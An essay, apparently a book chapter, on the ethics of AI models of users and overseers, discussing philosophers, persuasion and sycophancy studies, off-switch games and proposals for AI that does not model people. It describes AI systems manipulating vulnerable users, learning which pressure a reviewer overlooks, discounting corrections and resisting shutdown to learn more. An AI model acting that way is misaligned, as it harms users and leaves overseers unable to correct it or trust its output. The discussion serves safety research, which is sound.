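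Jorgensen's conditions become relevant when a guess leaves the user worse off. Suppose the assistant refuses a nurse's question about a dangerous dose because people who phrase it as she did often mean harm. She is denied an answer because of what other people did, and she can't avoid this because she doesn't know which words counted against her.

Telling her would help, but it would also help a poisoner. A similar worry is that criminals will learn which signs the police look for. Jorgensen replies that publishing a criterion is a problem only if it is loosely connected to what it is supposed to indicate, and people can easily change it without changing the thing itself. Students who know that law schools look at their test scores will practise reasoning, which makes them better candidates. But anyone can type "I'm a nurse", so the case for secrecy is stronger here. A developer could still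 give the nurse another way to show who she is, and avoid relying heavily on a cue that it can't disclose.

### Levinas on comprehending another person

The French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas offers a reason to be suspicious even of helpful models. In the 1951 essay that opens *Entre Nous* (1998), he says that understanding a particular thing means relating it to something general. To understand a hammer, for example, is to know what hammers are for, and it hardly matters which hammer it is. We want to understand people too, he says, but our relation with them goes beyond understanding because we also speak to them. In his view, we don't first work out what someone is and then begin to talk: "To understand a person is already to speak to him."

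The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emmanuel Levinas* explains that, for him, no one can know another person completely. The bookkeeper's friend can think of her as a second self, as people do with each other all the time, but this never captures all the ways she differs from the friend.

Levinas's point doesn't depend on how accurate the model is, so engineers couldn't refute it by building a better one. Suppose somebody builds a complete model of the bookkeeper, which correctly predicts that she will ask for help tonight and why. When she does ask, she is still addressing someone who ought to answer her. Consulting the model doesn't answer her, though it may make it easier to answer well.

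Levinas accepts that people want to understand one another, so it would be a stretch to say that he condemns all modelling. He gives a better argument against believing that a model is complete, at least if the believers conclude that they no longer need to hear from the person. Someone can make that mistake with a very poor model. A developer makes it by designing an assistant that learns two facts about the bookkeeper and stops asking. Her friend makes it by saying "I know you better than you know yourself" and talking over her. In the case of the secret model, nobody has drawn that conclusion or refused to listen to her. Levinas might doubt that the secret model amounts to understanding a person at all, but this is not yet a reason to think that it wrongs her.

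### Why it can be good to be known

If the friend knows as much about the bookkeeper as the secret model contains, something other than the amount of knowledge must explain why she welcomes the friend's knowledge but would probably resent the model. It could be that she knows her friend in return, that she chose to confide, that her friend listens when she objects, or that neither has much power over the other.

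Reciprocity is part of what makes friendship enjoyable, but one-sided knowledge isn't always wrong. A user knows her friend well and knows almost nothing about the company that models her, so reciprocity is an appealing way to distinguish the two. But her doctor may also know a great deal about her while revealing very little, and she may be glad of it. Parents know their babies in a way that babies can't match. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levinas held that the fundamental relation of responsibility is itself non-reciprocal. Mutual knowledge isn't always beneficial either, since two blackmailers may know each other thoroughly without either being better off.

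She also didn't choose to disclose everything her friend knows. The friend has seen her go quiet when a bill arrives, and noticing this is part of being a good friend. Voluntary disclosure matters mostly because it comes with terms for how the information may be used. She mentioned her savings so that her friend would stop suggesting expensive restaurants, and she could rightly be angry if the friend told her employer. She mentioned payday to the assistant to explain a date in a letter, so the company exceeds her terms if it uses the remark to build a profile, even though she typed it herself. Her consent also can't cover people who told the company nothing, though what she discloses may help it make guesses about them.

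Suppose instead that the friend stops listening. When the bookkeeper says she has changed, the friend smiles and replies, "You always say that." Even if the friend were never wrong, the bookkeeper would lose something, because she wants some say in how her friend sees her. An assistant can give her a little say by letting her edit its profile of her, provided that the edits change how it treats her. But willingness to be corrected isn't enough, because a company could correct its records promptly and still use them to calculate the smallest pay rise she would accept.

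Now suppose the friend becomes her manager. The friend knows no more about her than before, and is just as fond of her and just as ready to listen. She might still begin to watch what she says, because the friend can now cut her hours or dismiss her. Of the four explanations, inequality of power also accounts best for why the secret model is disturbing. The company could sell the model or use it to set the prices she pays, and perhaps only the company's restraint prevents this. Philip Pettit and other republican philosophers hold that people are unfree if they depend on someone's goodwill in this way, even if that person never abuses the power. If they are right, the company may wrong her by keeping the model, even before anyone opens it. If the company encrypted the model and destroyed the key, this objection would no longer apply, and she could complain only about how the company got the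 information or why it built the model.

Strict equality is too much to ask, since doctors and parents have far more power than patients and children. Patients accept this partly because doctors have a duty to act in their interest and can lose their licence if they don't. The friend is answerable less formally, since the bookkeeper can end the friendship and tell everyone why if the friend gossips. She can stop using an assistant too, but she will struggle to hold the company to account for inferences she has never seen.

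The company's power also doesn't depend on having a complete model of her, or even an accurate one. It can misjudge her every time and still profit, as long as its predictions are right often enough across a million users. Her friend can't make up for misjudging her by being right about other people, and would have to get to know her better or risk losing her.

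## How a model of a person becomes a means of influence

A company could use one model of the bookkeeper either to help her leave her job or to keep her chatting. To choose between replies, the assistant needs a *score* as well as the model. The score is a number for how good each outcome is, and the developers decide what it measures. The assistant then picks the reply a with the highest expected score:

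Σ_s p(s) × score(a, s)

Here p(s) is the user model's probability that she is in state s, and the sum is over all the states she might be in.

### One user model, two replies

Suppose the bookkeeper asks for another draft of her letter. The assistant estimates a 70% chance that she dreads her manager's reaction and a 30% chance that she only wants to get the tone right. It could send a direct reply that warns her the letter is becoming too vague to count as notice and offers to rehearse the conversation with her manager. Or it could send a soothing reply that praises her for being considerate, supplies a softer draft and asks how her manager has been making her feel. The figures in the table are invented.

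| Reply and her state | Benefit to her (0–10) | Chance of a high rating | Further messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, if she dreads the reaction | 8 | 30% | 2 |
| Direct, if she wants the right tone | 6 | 60% | 2 |
| Soothing, if she dreads the reaction | 2 | 80% | 12 |
| Soothing, if she wants the right tone | 5 | 50% | 4 |
| **Direct, expected** | 7.4 | 39% | 2 |
| **Soothing, expected** | 2.9 | 71% | 9.6 |

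The assistant sends the direct reply if it is scored on how much the reply benefits her, and the soothing one if it is scored on her rating or the length of the conversation.

When the assistant is scored by her rating, a more accurate model of her can leave her worse off. Suppose she dreads her manager's reaction. An assistant with no information about her might assume that only 10% of people asking for another draft feel that way. It would expect a high rating 57% of the time for the direct reply and 53% for the soothing one, so it would send the direct reply, which is worth 8 points to her. Once it puts the chance that she is afraid above one in six, it switches to the soothing reply, which is worth 2. A rough guess is enough to cause this switch, though a complete model would make it with more confidence.

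Most chat assistants don't work through a table like this before replying. Training has a similar effect in advance, because developers adjust the model towards the kinds of reply that scored well. This can happen without developers wanting the bookkeeper to stay in her job. They may use ratings simply because users supply them within seconds, whereas nobody will ask her in three months whether the advice was good.

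### Informing, persuading and manipulating

To *inform* someone is to give her true and relevant information and leave the conclusion to her. To *persuade* her is to aim at a particular conclusion by offering reasons she can weigh. To *manipulate* her is to move her towards a belief or action by bypassing her judgement, for example by playing on a fear or leaving out the fact that would have made her object. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be intentional. The definition here doesn't require intent, so it can apply to AI systems that may have no intentions.

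Informing the bookkeeper requires knowing what she is deciding and what she hasn't yet found out. Persuading her also requires some knowledge of what she cares about, because a reason that means nothing to her won't change her mind. To manipulate her, a system needs information about where her judgement is weak, such as which worry makes her ignore all the others or what time of night she stops checking things.

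An assistant can use the same fact to inform, persuade or manipulate someone. Suppose it knows that a user who is considering leaving her job worries about rent. It could inform her that she can claim payment for 11 days of unused leave. It could try to persuade her to resign this month because the payment would cover her rent until she finds work. Or it could tell her at midnight how many people regret leaving a job without savings, and not mention the leave. Everything in the midnight message might be true, so a rule that listed forbidden facts or only banned false statements would not distinguish manipulation from the other two uses. Legal prohibitions on manipulation face the same problem.

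Deception and honest persuasion can both lose their force when a person learns of the attempt to influence her. Whether the influence would survive discovery is therefore not enough to tell them apart. The midnight message would stop working if she learned that the assistant had left out the leave payment to keep her in her job. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's intention to persuade them made it less persuasive, even though 95.7% of its claims scored above the study's threshold for accuracy. People may reasonably discount an argument from someone with an agenda. So it also matters why the influence fails. She may have become wary of the source, or she may have seen that she never had a good reason to stay.

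### How much personal data add to persuasion

To measure how much persuasion depends on a user model, researchers have to keep the persuader the same and vary the information it has about the person. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did this in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), with 900 people in 600 short online debates. Each participant argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

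When GPT-4 had personal details about the participants it debated, the odds that they ended up agreeing more with it were 81.2% higher than for participants who debated humans without such details. When GPT-4 lacked the details, the odds were 21.9% higher than for that group, a difference that could be due to chance. Having the details did not make human opponents measurably more persuasive.

The experiment was too small to establish whether the personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive. The test is to compare GPT-4 with and without them, and the original article got this comparison wrong. Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) puts the increase in odds at 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07 instead of the 0.04 first reported), so the details may have helped a great deal or not at all.

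Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) answered this question more precisely in a much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science*. They had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. Some of the models received the participant's initial opinion and their reasons for it. Others had also trained on such material, together with nine facts such as age and party affiliation. In another version, a second model used all this information to select the most persuasive of several replies.

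A conversation without personal data moved people's opinions by 8.5 points on a 100-point scale. Personal data added 0.43 points on average, about 5% of the total effect, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point. The table compares this with other changes that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, but the ranking is rough because the starting points differed.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
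|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Selecting the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

The methods that made models more persuasive tended to increase the number of checkable claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. These methods also made the models less accurate.

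*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to AI by about 21 pence, compared with a chat on an unrelated subject.

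The most likely source of this advantage is the speed at which AI produces text. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. These experiments didn't measure what personal data would add, but they suggest that a system can be very persuasive without knowing much about the person. Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

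Smaller studies of personalisation have had mixed results. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), one team found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones, and the mixed results may come partly from different ways of personalising. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. A company that acts on an inaccurate user model may therefore lose influence, so the many errors in today's profiles give people some accidental protection.

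The 5% figure measures only the value of a file supplied in advance, because the model without personal data could still read what the participant wrote during the conversation and adapt to it. The file contained a few facts and a paragraph of opinion, far less than two years of private messages, let alone a complete model. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, cautioned that their earlier finding of no benefit from demographic tailoring might be a lower bound. The participants were also discussing government policy with a stranger. The bookkeeper's decision about her job depends on facts about her own life, so a persuader who knew those facts might gain more.

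### Singling out susceptible users

An average can also hide large effects on a few people. If personal data added 21.5 points of persuasion for one person in fifty and nothing for everyone else, the average gain would be 0.43 points, the same as the average reported in the *Science* study. There is no evidence in that study that this happened, but training on user feedback can produce such a pattern.

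In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning to get approval from simulated users, as a company might train on thumbs-up ratings. The models reliably learned to get it through manipulation and deception. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users and behaved properly with the rest.

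To see why training would favour this, suppose 70% of all users approve of an honest reply, while 95% of the vulnerable users and 20% of the others approve of a manipulative one.

| Policy | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Manipulate everyone | 21.5% |
| Be honest with everyone | 70.0% |
| Manipulate only the vulnerable 2% | 70.5% |

If a system can't tell users apart, its best policy is honesty. A user model makes the third policy possible, and training can favour that policy even for a gain of only half a percentage point. It would also be hard to catch. An auditor who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance (0.98^100) of seeing no vulnerable users, and would otherwise probably see one or two bad replies among many good ones.

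The experiment shows that such targeting can arise without anyone designing it. The user model needs to pick out only one trait, and can be wrong about everything else. Because the users were simulated and the AI models tested are now old, the experiment doesn't show how often commercial assistants target users this way.

### Memory and flattery

Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a language model agrees with users or flatters them instead of giving accurate answers or good advice. A memory of the user gives the model more to agree with. *PersistBench* (2026) identifies several kinds of stored information that can lead to sycophancy, including strong opinions, details of how users see themselves and claims of expertise. For example, if the bookkeeper's profile records that she "knows employment law", the assistant may accept her mistaken belief that she can't give notice before the end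 of the month.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with real chat histories. Over two weeks, 38 US college students each put about 90 of their everyday questions to the researchers' chatbot. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without those histories, and another model judged whether each answer acknowledged that the person asking had done anything wrong.

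When the models had a memory profile distilled from the student's conversations, overly agreeable answers increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five, showed no significant change, so developers may be able to avoid the problem. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable when it had the full conversations, but not when it had the profile.

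Some of this agreeableness did not depend on information about the user. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Pro also became more agreeable after being given artificial conversations that did not come from any participant. By contrast, Jain and colleagues found that political explanations leaned further towards a participant's views only when the model could infer those views accurately.

The way a system stores its memories also affects how sycophantic it is. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with giving the model the old conversations, and found more sycophancy with the memory systems. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts facts for storage, possibly because extraction drops the doubts and context around a remark. For example, "I sometimes think I'm too soft for this job" might become "feels unsuited to her job", and the assistant would then agree with a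 firmer opinion than the user expressed.

### Different answers for different people

Stored profiles can also change answers that have nothing to do with the user. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 language models a standard test of emotional understanding. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the model has to choose what he most likely feels. The correct answer is joy, whether the user is rich or poor, because Kevin isn't the user. The researchers removed questions where human reviewers thought the answer might reasonably vary with a person's background.

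They then added a user profile to the model's instructions. Each profile had one version with money, connections and opportunities, and another with obstacles in their place. Scores changed significantly for 11 of the 15 models, nearly always for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 90.9% to 80.1% with the advantaged profiles and 77.4% with the disadvantaged ones. Six models did significantly worse with disadvantaged profiles than with advantaged ones, by between 1.3 and 5.2 percentage points, while one small model did better. Some models also gave worse emotional advice to users of a particular age or gender.

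These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the gaps between rich and poor users were mostly smaller than the loss from having any profile at all. But such an error is still a form of influence. If the bookkeeper asks why her colleague has gone quiet, and the assistant reads his silence as resentment because her profile mentions money troubles, she may treat him differently. The assistant earns no reward for this, and she would have to see the answer it gives a richer user to notice.

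Fang and colleagues reduced the gap in two small models by training them on 500 examples of answers that ignored irrelevant profiles. The models also became slightly worse at following instructions, so teaching a model when to ignore a profile may weaken its other abilities.

### Whether users stop judging for themselves

Someone who gets well-fitted advice every day may stop checking it, but there is little evidence so far that user models cause this. At the end of their five-day trial, Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to list unusual uses for a household object and gave them AI suggestions, some of them impossible. People who had used a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others. Those whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis and may not replicate.

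Participants whose chatbot had no personal information, and those whose chatbot had a memory, became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those whose chatbot worked from a survey didn't show the same drop with friends and experts, so the change can't be an effect of personalisation in general. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial doesn't show how people who used none would have answered. A lasting loss of judgement would probably take longer than five days to appear.

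There is stronger evidence that people have trouble judging what a persuasive AI tells them. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up (r = 0.05). Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. This problem doesn't depend on a user model, but it means that if the assistant tells the bookkeeper something false because it suits her fears, she can't count on noticing.

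### Véliz on prediction as power

The philosopher Carissa Véliz has a broader objection to predicting people. Her book *Prophecy* (2026) follows prediction from ancient oracles to AI and concludes that it "cannot be disentangled from power" (quoted in Publishers Weekly's review). According to her publisher, Penguin (2026), she argues that prediction mainly promises power over other people, not knowledge of the future.

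Carissa Véliz argues that statements about the future are not yet facts. A bank's prediction that someone will default is neither true nor false, but the bank treats it as information about him and refuses the loan. Predictions about people also often affect the outcomes they predict, and tend to fulfil themselves. Because the refusal looks like a response to a fact, nobody seems to have chosen it. Hertford College, where Véliz teaches, describes this as hiding accountability and depriving people of agency. She compares predictions to orders, which people can defy, and thinks a free society needs better preparation and less prediction. In a Lawfare interview, *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (2026), she also argues that democracy and a good life both need uncertainty.

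Véliz's claim about facts is the weakest part of her argument. The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), a review of the book, objects that two plus two will still equal four tomorrow, and that this seems true already. But the rest of her argument doesn't depend on this claim. Even if it were already true that the bookkeeper will stay another year, an assistant that hid her leave payment to keep her there would be exercising power over her.

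Her point about accountability applies well to the two replies. The soothing reply looks like the result of a prediction about the bookkeeper, who does tend to rate such replies highly, but it also depends on a decision by someone at the company to count ratings rather than her benefit. The bookkeeper could reasonably ask that person to explain the decision.

Prediction can also give more power to the person it concerns. In the *Odyssey*, Circe tells Odysseus what the Sirens' song does to sailors, so he has his crew tie him to the mast before they come within earshot. Without her prediction he would have been less free, because he would have steered for the rocks. The smoker who wants to quit could use a forecast the same way. If her assistant can tell that she nearly always gives in on mornings after a bad night, it can warn her the evening before, and she can leave her bank card at home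 to keep the prediction from coming true. The forecast helps her only if she plans around it and doesn't treat it as an excuse.

Prediction can also protect people. Suppose an elderly man asks an assistant to help him move £9,000 to a "safe account" because a police officer phoned and told him to do it without discussing it with his daughter. The assistant estimates that he is probably being defrauded and that he trusts anyone who sounds official. It tells him that the police don't ask people to move money, and suggests ringing his bank on the number on his card. To help him, the assistant has to recognise the same weakness that the fraudster is exploiting. A ban on modelling vulnerability would stop the assistant from doing this, while the fraudster would still know about the weakness.

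Véliz could reply that preparation would work better here. If banks delayed every large transfer to a new account by a day, they would protect this man without predicting anything about him, and would also protect people no model had flagged. That reply is good where a general precaution causes little trouble, but it works less well for the smoker, since shops will not stop selling cigarettes on the mornings when she is likely to give in. A delay would also be a nuisance to someone buying a car that afternoon, while a warning takes an honest customer a few seconds.

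Prediction still brings power in these cases, since the assistant that warns the old man is influencing him too. But the cases suggest that the person being predicted can sometimes hold that power. The smoker asked for the warning, knows what the assistant predicts about her and can switch it off. A tobacco company with an equally accurate forecast could use it to send her a discount code after every bad night.

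## Models of overseers and the proposal to leave minds unmodelled

The smoker can switch off her assistant's warnings, but she can't see how the company trained it or what it tells other people. She depends on overseers for that, including the reviewer who reads a sample of conversations and flags replies that pressure users. An assistant that can predict him may be able to write bad replies that he won't flag, and it may also have less reason to let him correct it. Some researchers have therefore proposed building advanced AI systems that don't model people at all.

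### Why a predictable reviewer is a weaker check

Suppose an assistant drafts replies about quitting a job. Half are good replies that leave users free to decide, and half are bad ones that put pressure on them. A reviewer passes 90% of the good replies and 20% of the bad ones, so 82% of the replies he passes are good (0.45 ÷ 0.55). The assistant then learns from his verdicts which kinds of pressure he overlooks, and uses only those. He reads as carefully as before but now passes 80% of the bad replies, so only 53% of the replies he passes are good (0.45 ÷ 0.85). If the assistant could predict him perfectly and drafted only replies he would pass, half of them could still be bad, and the company would learn nothing from his approval.

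This can happen because the replies he approves aren't always the ones he wants. He wants replies that let users make up their own minds, but in a few minutes' reading he can only judge whether a reply seems to do that. The two usually coincide, so an assistant that aims for his approval will mostly do what he wants. It will go wrong mainly where he makes mistakes, which is where the company most needs a check. Nobody has to intend this, because training on his verdicts rewards any reply he approves.

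### Deference in the off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine has reason to let a person stop it. In their game, a robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain about U.

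If the robot decides alone, it acts when it expects U to be positive and otherwise switches itself off. This is worth max(E[U], 0), where E means the average over everything the robot considers possible. If it defers to a human who always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when U is positive, which is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Deferring to such a human is therefore never worth less than deciding alone.

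Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to add the sympathetic paragraph about how hard it is to find work. Adding it is worth +10 if it serves what the reviewer wants for users and −10 if it doesn't.

| Assistant's confidence that U = +10 | Decides alone | Defers to a perfect reviewer | Defers to one who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

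If the assistant is 60% confident that the paragraph is good, deciding alone is worth 2 points (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). Deferring to a perfect reviewer is worth 6, because he would block the paragraph whenever it was bad. At 99% confidence, deferring to him gains only 0.1, because the paragraph is almost never bad. If the reviewer instead errs 5% of the time, he will stop a good paragraph more often than he catches a bad one, and deferring becomes worse than acting alone. With these payoffs, an assistant that thinks the paragraph is more likely good than bad should defer only if its own chance of being wrong is greater than the reviewer's.

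Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version. A robot that is uncertain whether U is positive or negative always has a reason to defer to a perfectly rational human. A robot that is certain of U does no worse by deferring to such a human, but it has a reason to override anyone less reliable. They think it sometimes should, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. The car has a clear task and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so showing him a big red off switch would be irresponsible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of human error.

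These results imply that an assistant that understood the reviewer's wishes better would make fewer mistakes but gain less by waiting for him. If it could predict his decision with certainty, it would gain nothing by waiting. A partial model is dangerous if it makes the assistant overconfident. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure of its judgements but right only 80% of the time. It will act alone, which is worth 6 points on average, although deferring to the reviewer, who errs 5% of the time, would be worth 7.5. Developers can't solve this by making the assistant as unsure as possible, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should represent its uncertainty accurately.

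The game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In one example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and the assistant has obtained code that works on only one of them. She knows which system she has, the assistant knows which code it has, and neither can tell the other. Matching code earns 3 points on the old system and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new system loses 1 point because it fails harmlessly, but new code on the old system loses 5 because it crashes the computer.

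All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks permission, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which earns them both 1 point on average. They earn 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So a system that shares a perfectly rational person's goals can still do better by sometimes not deferring to her. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often.

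They prove that an assistant that observes everything the human observes never needs to defer. The assistant sees everything in a conversation that the reviewer sees, so the reviewer's advantage is that he knows what he wants. A complete model of him would remove that advantage. But in the game, only the outcome of each decision counts. People who rely on the reviewer may want a human to decide even if a system would decide slightly better, because they can question him and the company can replace him.

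### The problem of fully updated deference

A system that defers only because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that such a system could resist correction even earlier because it expects to learn more.

Suppose a system thinks people want one of three outcomes, A, B or C, and starts working towards A. It sees its programmers heading for the off switch and concludes that A was wrong, which leaves B and C equally likely. On an invented scale, a compromise between B and C would be worth 5 points whichever was right. Shutting down would be worth 7, because people would then pursue the right outcome themselves, though less efficiently. But the system could get 10 points by avoiding shutdown, finding out whether people want B or C, and then achieving it. It can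 foresee this while it is still uncertain, so it has a reason to resist now.

If people want B or C, they might not mind much. The serious danger is that they want something not on the system's list. They would then need to switch it off, but the system would expect to learn what they want once it had gathered more evidence.

Arbital argues that designers can't avoid this by making the system believe that it can't learn which outcome is right. The system defers because it thinks people's behaviour reflects what they really want, which means it can learn from that behaviour. Without that belief, it would have no reason to defer. Some uncertainty may be impossible to remove by watching people. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when an action would be best under two different goals, seeing someone take it can't make a system certain which goal she has. But in Arbital's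 argument, the remaining uncertainty doesn't keep the system deferring, because once it expects to learn nothing more, it will do whatever is best on average across the remaining possibilities.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange about this between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the objection originated. Russell replied that a system should never become certain of something false unless its designers had ruled out the truth from the start. Until it was certain, it would act cautiously and ask permission. It would treat "keep running and observe" as one more action that people might veto, and he saw no problem with this if the action was guaranteed to be harmless. Even if the designers had ruled out the exact truth, he argued,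 a system that settled on something 0.1% different could still give people 99.9% of what they wanted, probably far more than they could achieve alone.

Yudkowsky answered that a system stops asking once it no longer expects useful new evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He also thought that any rule for learning human values that anyone currently knows how to write down would end up far from those values. According to *Astral Codex Ten*, the disagreement depends on whether a system could end up with a wrong model of what people want that they can no longer correct. Yudkowsky's argument holds if this is possible, and Russell's holds otherwise.

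As a small example of such a model, suppose an assistant has learned, correctly, that the reviewer flags more replies when he is tired. When he flags the sympathetic paragraph at six in the evening, the assistant attributes the flag to tiredness and gives it little weight. When he flags the paragraph again the next evening, the assistant does the same. Its model of his behaviour is fairly accurate, but it is still wrong about what he wants. An assistant that had not learned this pattern would have accepted the correction.

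Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that programming errors in the range of goals a system considers possible can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. He suggested looking for systems that would obey as long as one small, verified part worked correctly, even if the rest of their model of human values was wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) relies on built-in safety values instead of uncertainty about preferences, and proves that a small set of them is enough to keep a system correctable in an adapted version of the game by Garber and colleagues. Under approaches like these, the assistant would accept the reviewer's correction no matter how well it thought it knew him.

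Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that existing arguments show advanced AI would resist shutdown when its actions threatened a catastrophe. A system might have many goals, including respect for people's preferences, and a catastrophe would defeat many of them. He also argues that proposed solutions make systems perform considerably worse, so developers should know how likely resistance is before adopting them. His objection is fair, but an assistant that discounted the reviewer's evening verdicts would already be harder to correct, even though that case involves no catastrophe.

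### The case against modelling people

Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that researchers should put more effort into safe AI that doesn't model people. They wrote about artificial general intelligence, AI with broad abilities at or above human level, but some of their reasons apply to much weaker systems.

The first argument for leaving minds unmodelled is that audits are less independent when the system being audited models humans. Suppose an AI system designs a transit network for a new city, and engineers check the design before building it. If the system knows a lot about transport and nothing about engineers, a convincing design is good evidence of a sound one. If it also knows what engineers find convincing, the design may convince them because of that knowledge rather than because it is sound. Kumar and Garrabrant compare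 this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers. The higher her mark, the less certain it is that she knows the subject and not just the exam.

Leaving out human models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. When engineers reject a flawed design, they adjust the system and try again, and after enough rounds they may end up with a system whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection is weaker than the effect of including human models, because it happens only at each audit, whereas a system with a model of the engineers can use that model throughout the design process.

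The second reason for the proposal is that bugs could do more damage in a system that knows about people. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of a system's goal, it will pursue the opposite of what she intended. That could be terrible if the goal described human wellbeing, but less so if it concerned abstract puzzles. A small change could also turn a system that models people accurately into one that manipulates them. And if a system's goals include protecting the right things, people could threaten those things to make it do what they want.

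The remaining reasons depend more on the models resembling people. A system that predicts people well might create something inside itself that pursues its own goals, since the people it is trying to predict do so. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling increases this risk only slightly. They also worry that a detailed model of a person might be able to suffer.

Garrabrant later considered a different reason most important. People who monitor a system's reasoning may be able to tell whether it is thinking about physics or about people, but it is much harder to tell whether it is trying to help those people or manipulate them. A rule against all thinking about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a rule against manipulation. The reviewer has the same difficulty with the sympathetic paragraph, because a kind adviser might also have written it.

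### An AI limited to approved models of minds

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that carries out limited tasks and can't model minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. It could be very good at understanding materials and machines. The hope is that such an AI would be easier to make safe and still able to do important work.

The restriction would be difficult to define and enforce. The AI would have to detect whenever it was modelling a person, including when it modelled something that people affect. A system that plans a power grid, for example, has to know that demand rises at six in the evening. A curve showing the rise seems harmless, but a system that tried to explain it might start reasoning about tired parents, cooking and cold houses. Human monitors could approve each new subject, but Arbital notes that they would struggle if the system needed approval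 every second.

Arbital suggests a possible exception for the programmers, in which the AI could have a more sophisticated model of some of their intentions, as long as the model wasn't good enough for the AI to manipulate them psychologically. That is close to what an overseer would want, but nobody knows how to set that limit. For example, an assistant that understands why the reviewer objects to "are you sure?" has also learned something about how to apply the same pressure in more acceptable words.

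One sceptical commenter on the proposal would find it shocking if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. The commenter also finds it hard to imagine an AI that people could control only while it wasn't thinking about them. Such an AI would probably have a deeper fault that would cause trouble in some other way.

### Whether a model of a person could suffer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *mind crime* for mistreating conscious beings that exist inside a computer. Suppose a company tests 1,000 harsh messages on a simulation of the bookkeeper to find out which would keep her in her job. If the simulation can feel, the company has frightened a conscious being 1,000 times before sending the real bookkeeper any message.

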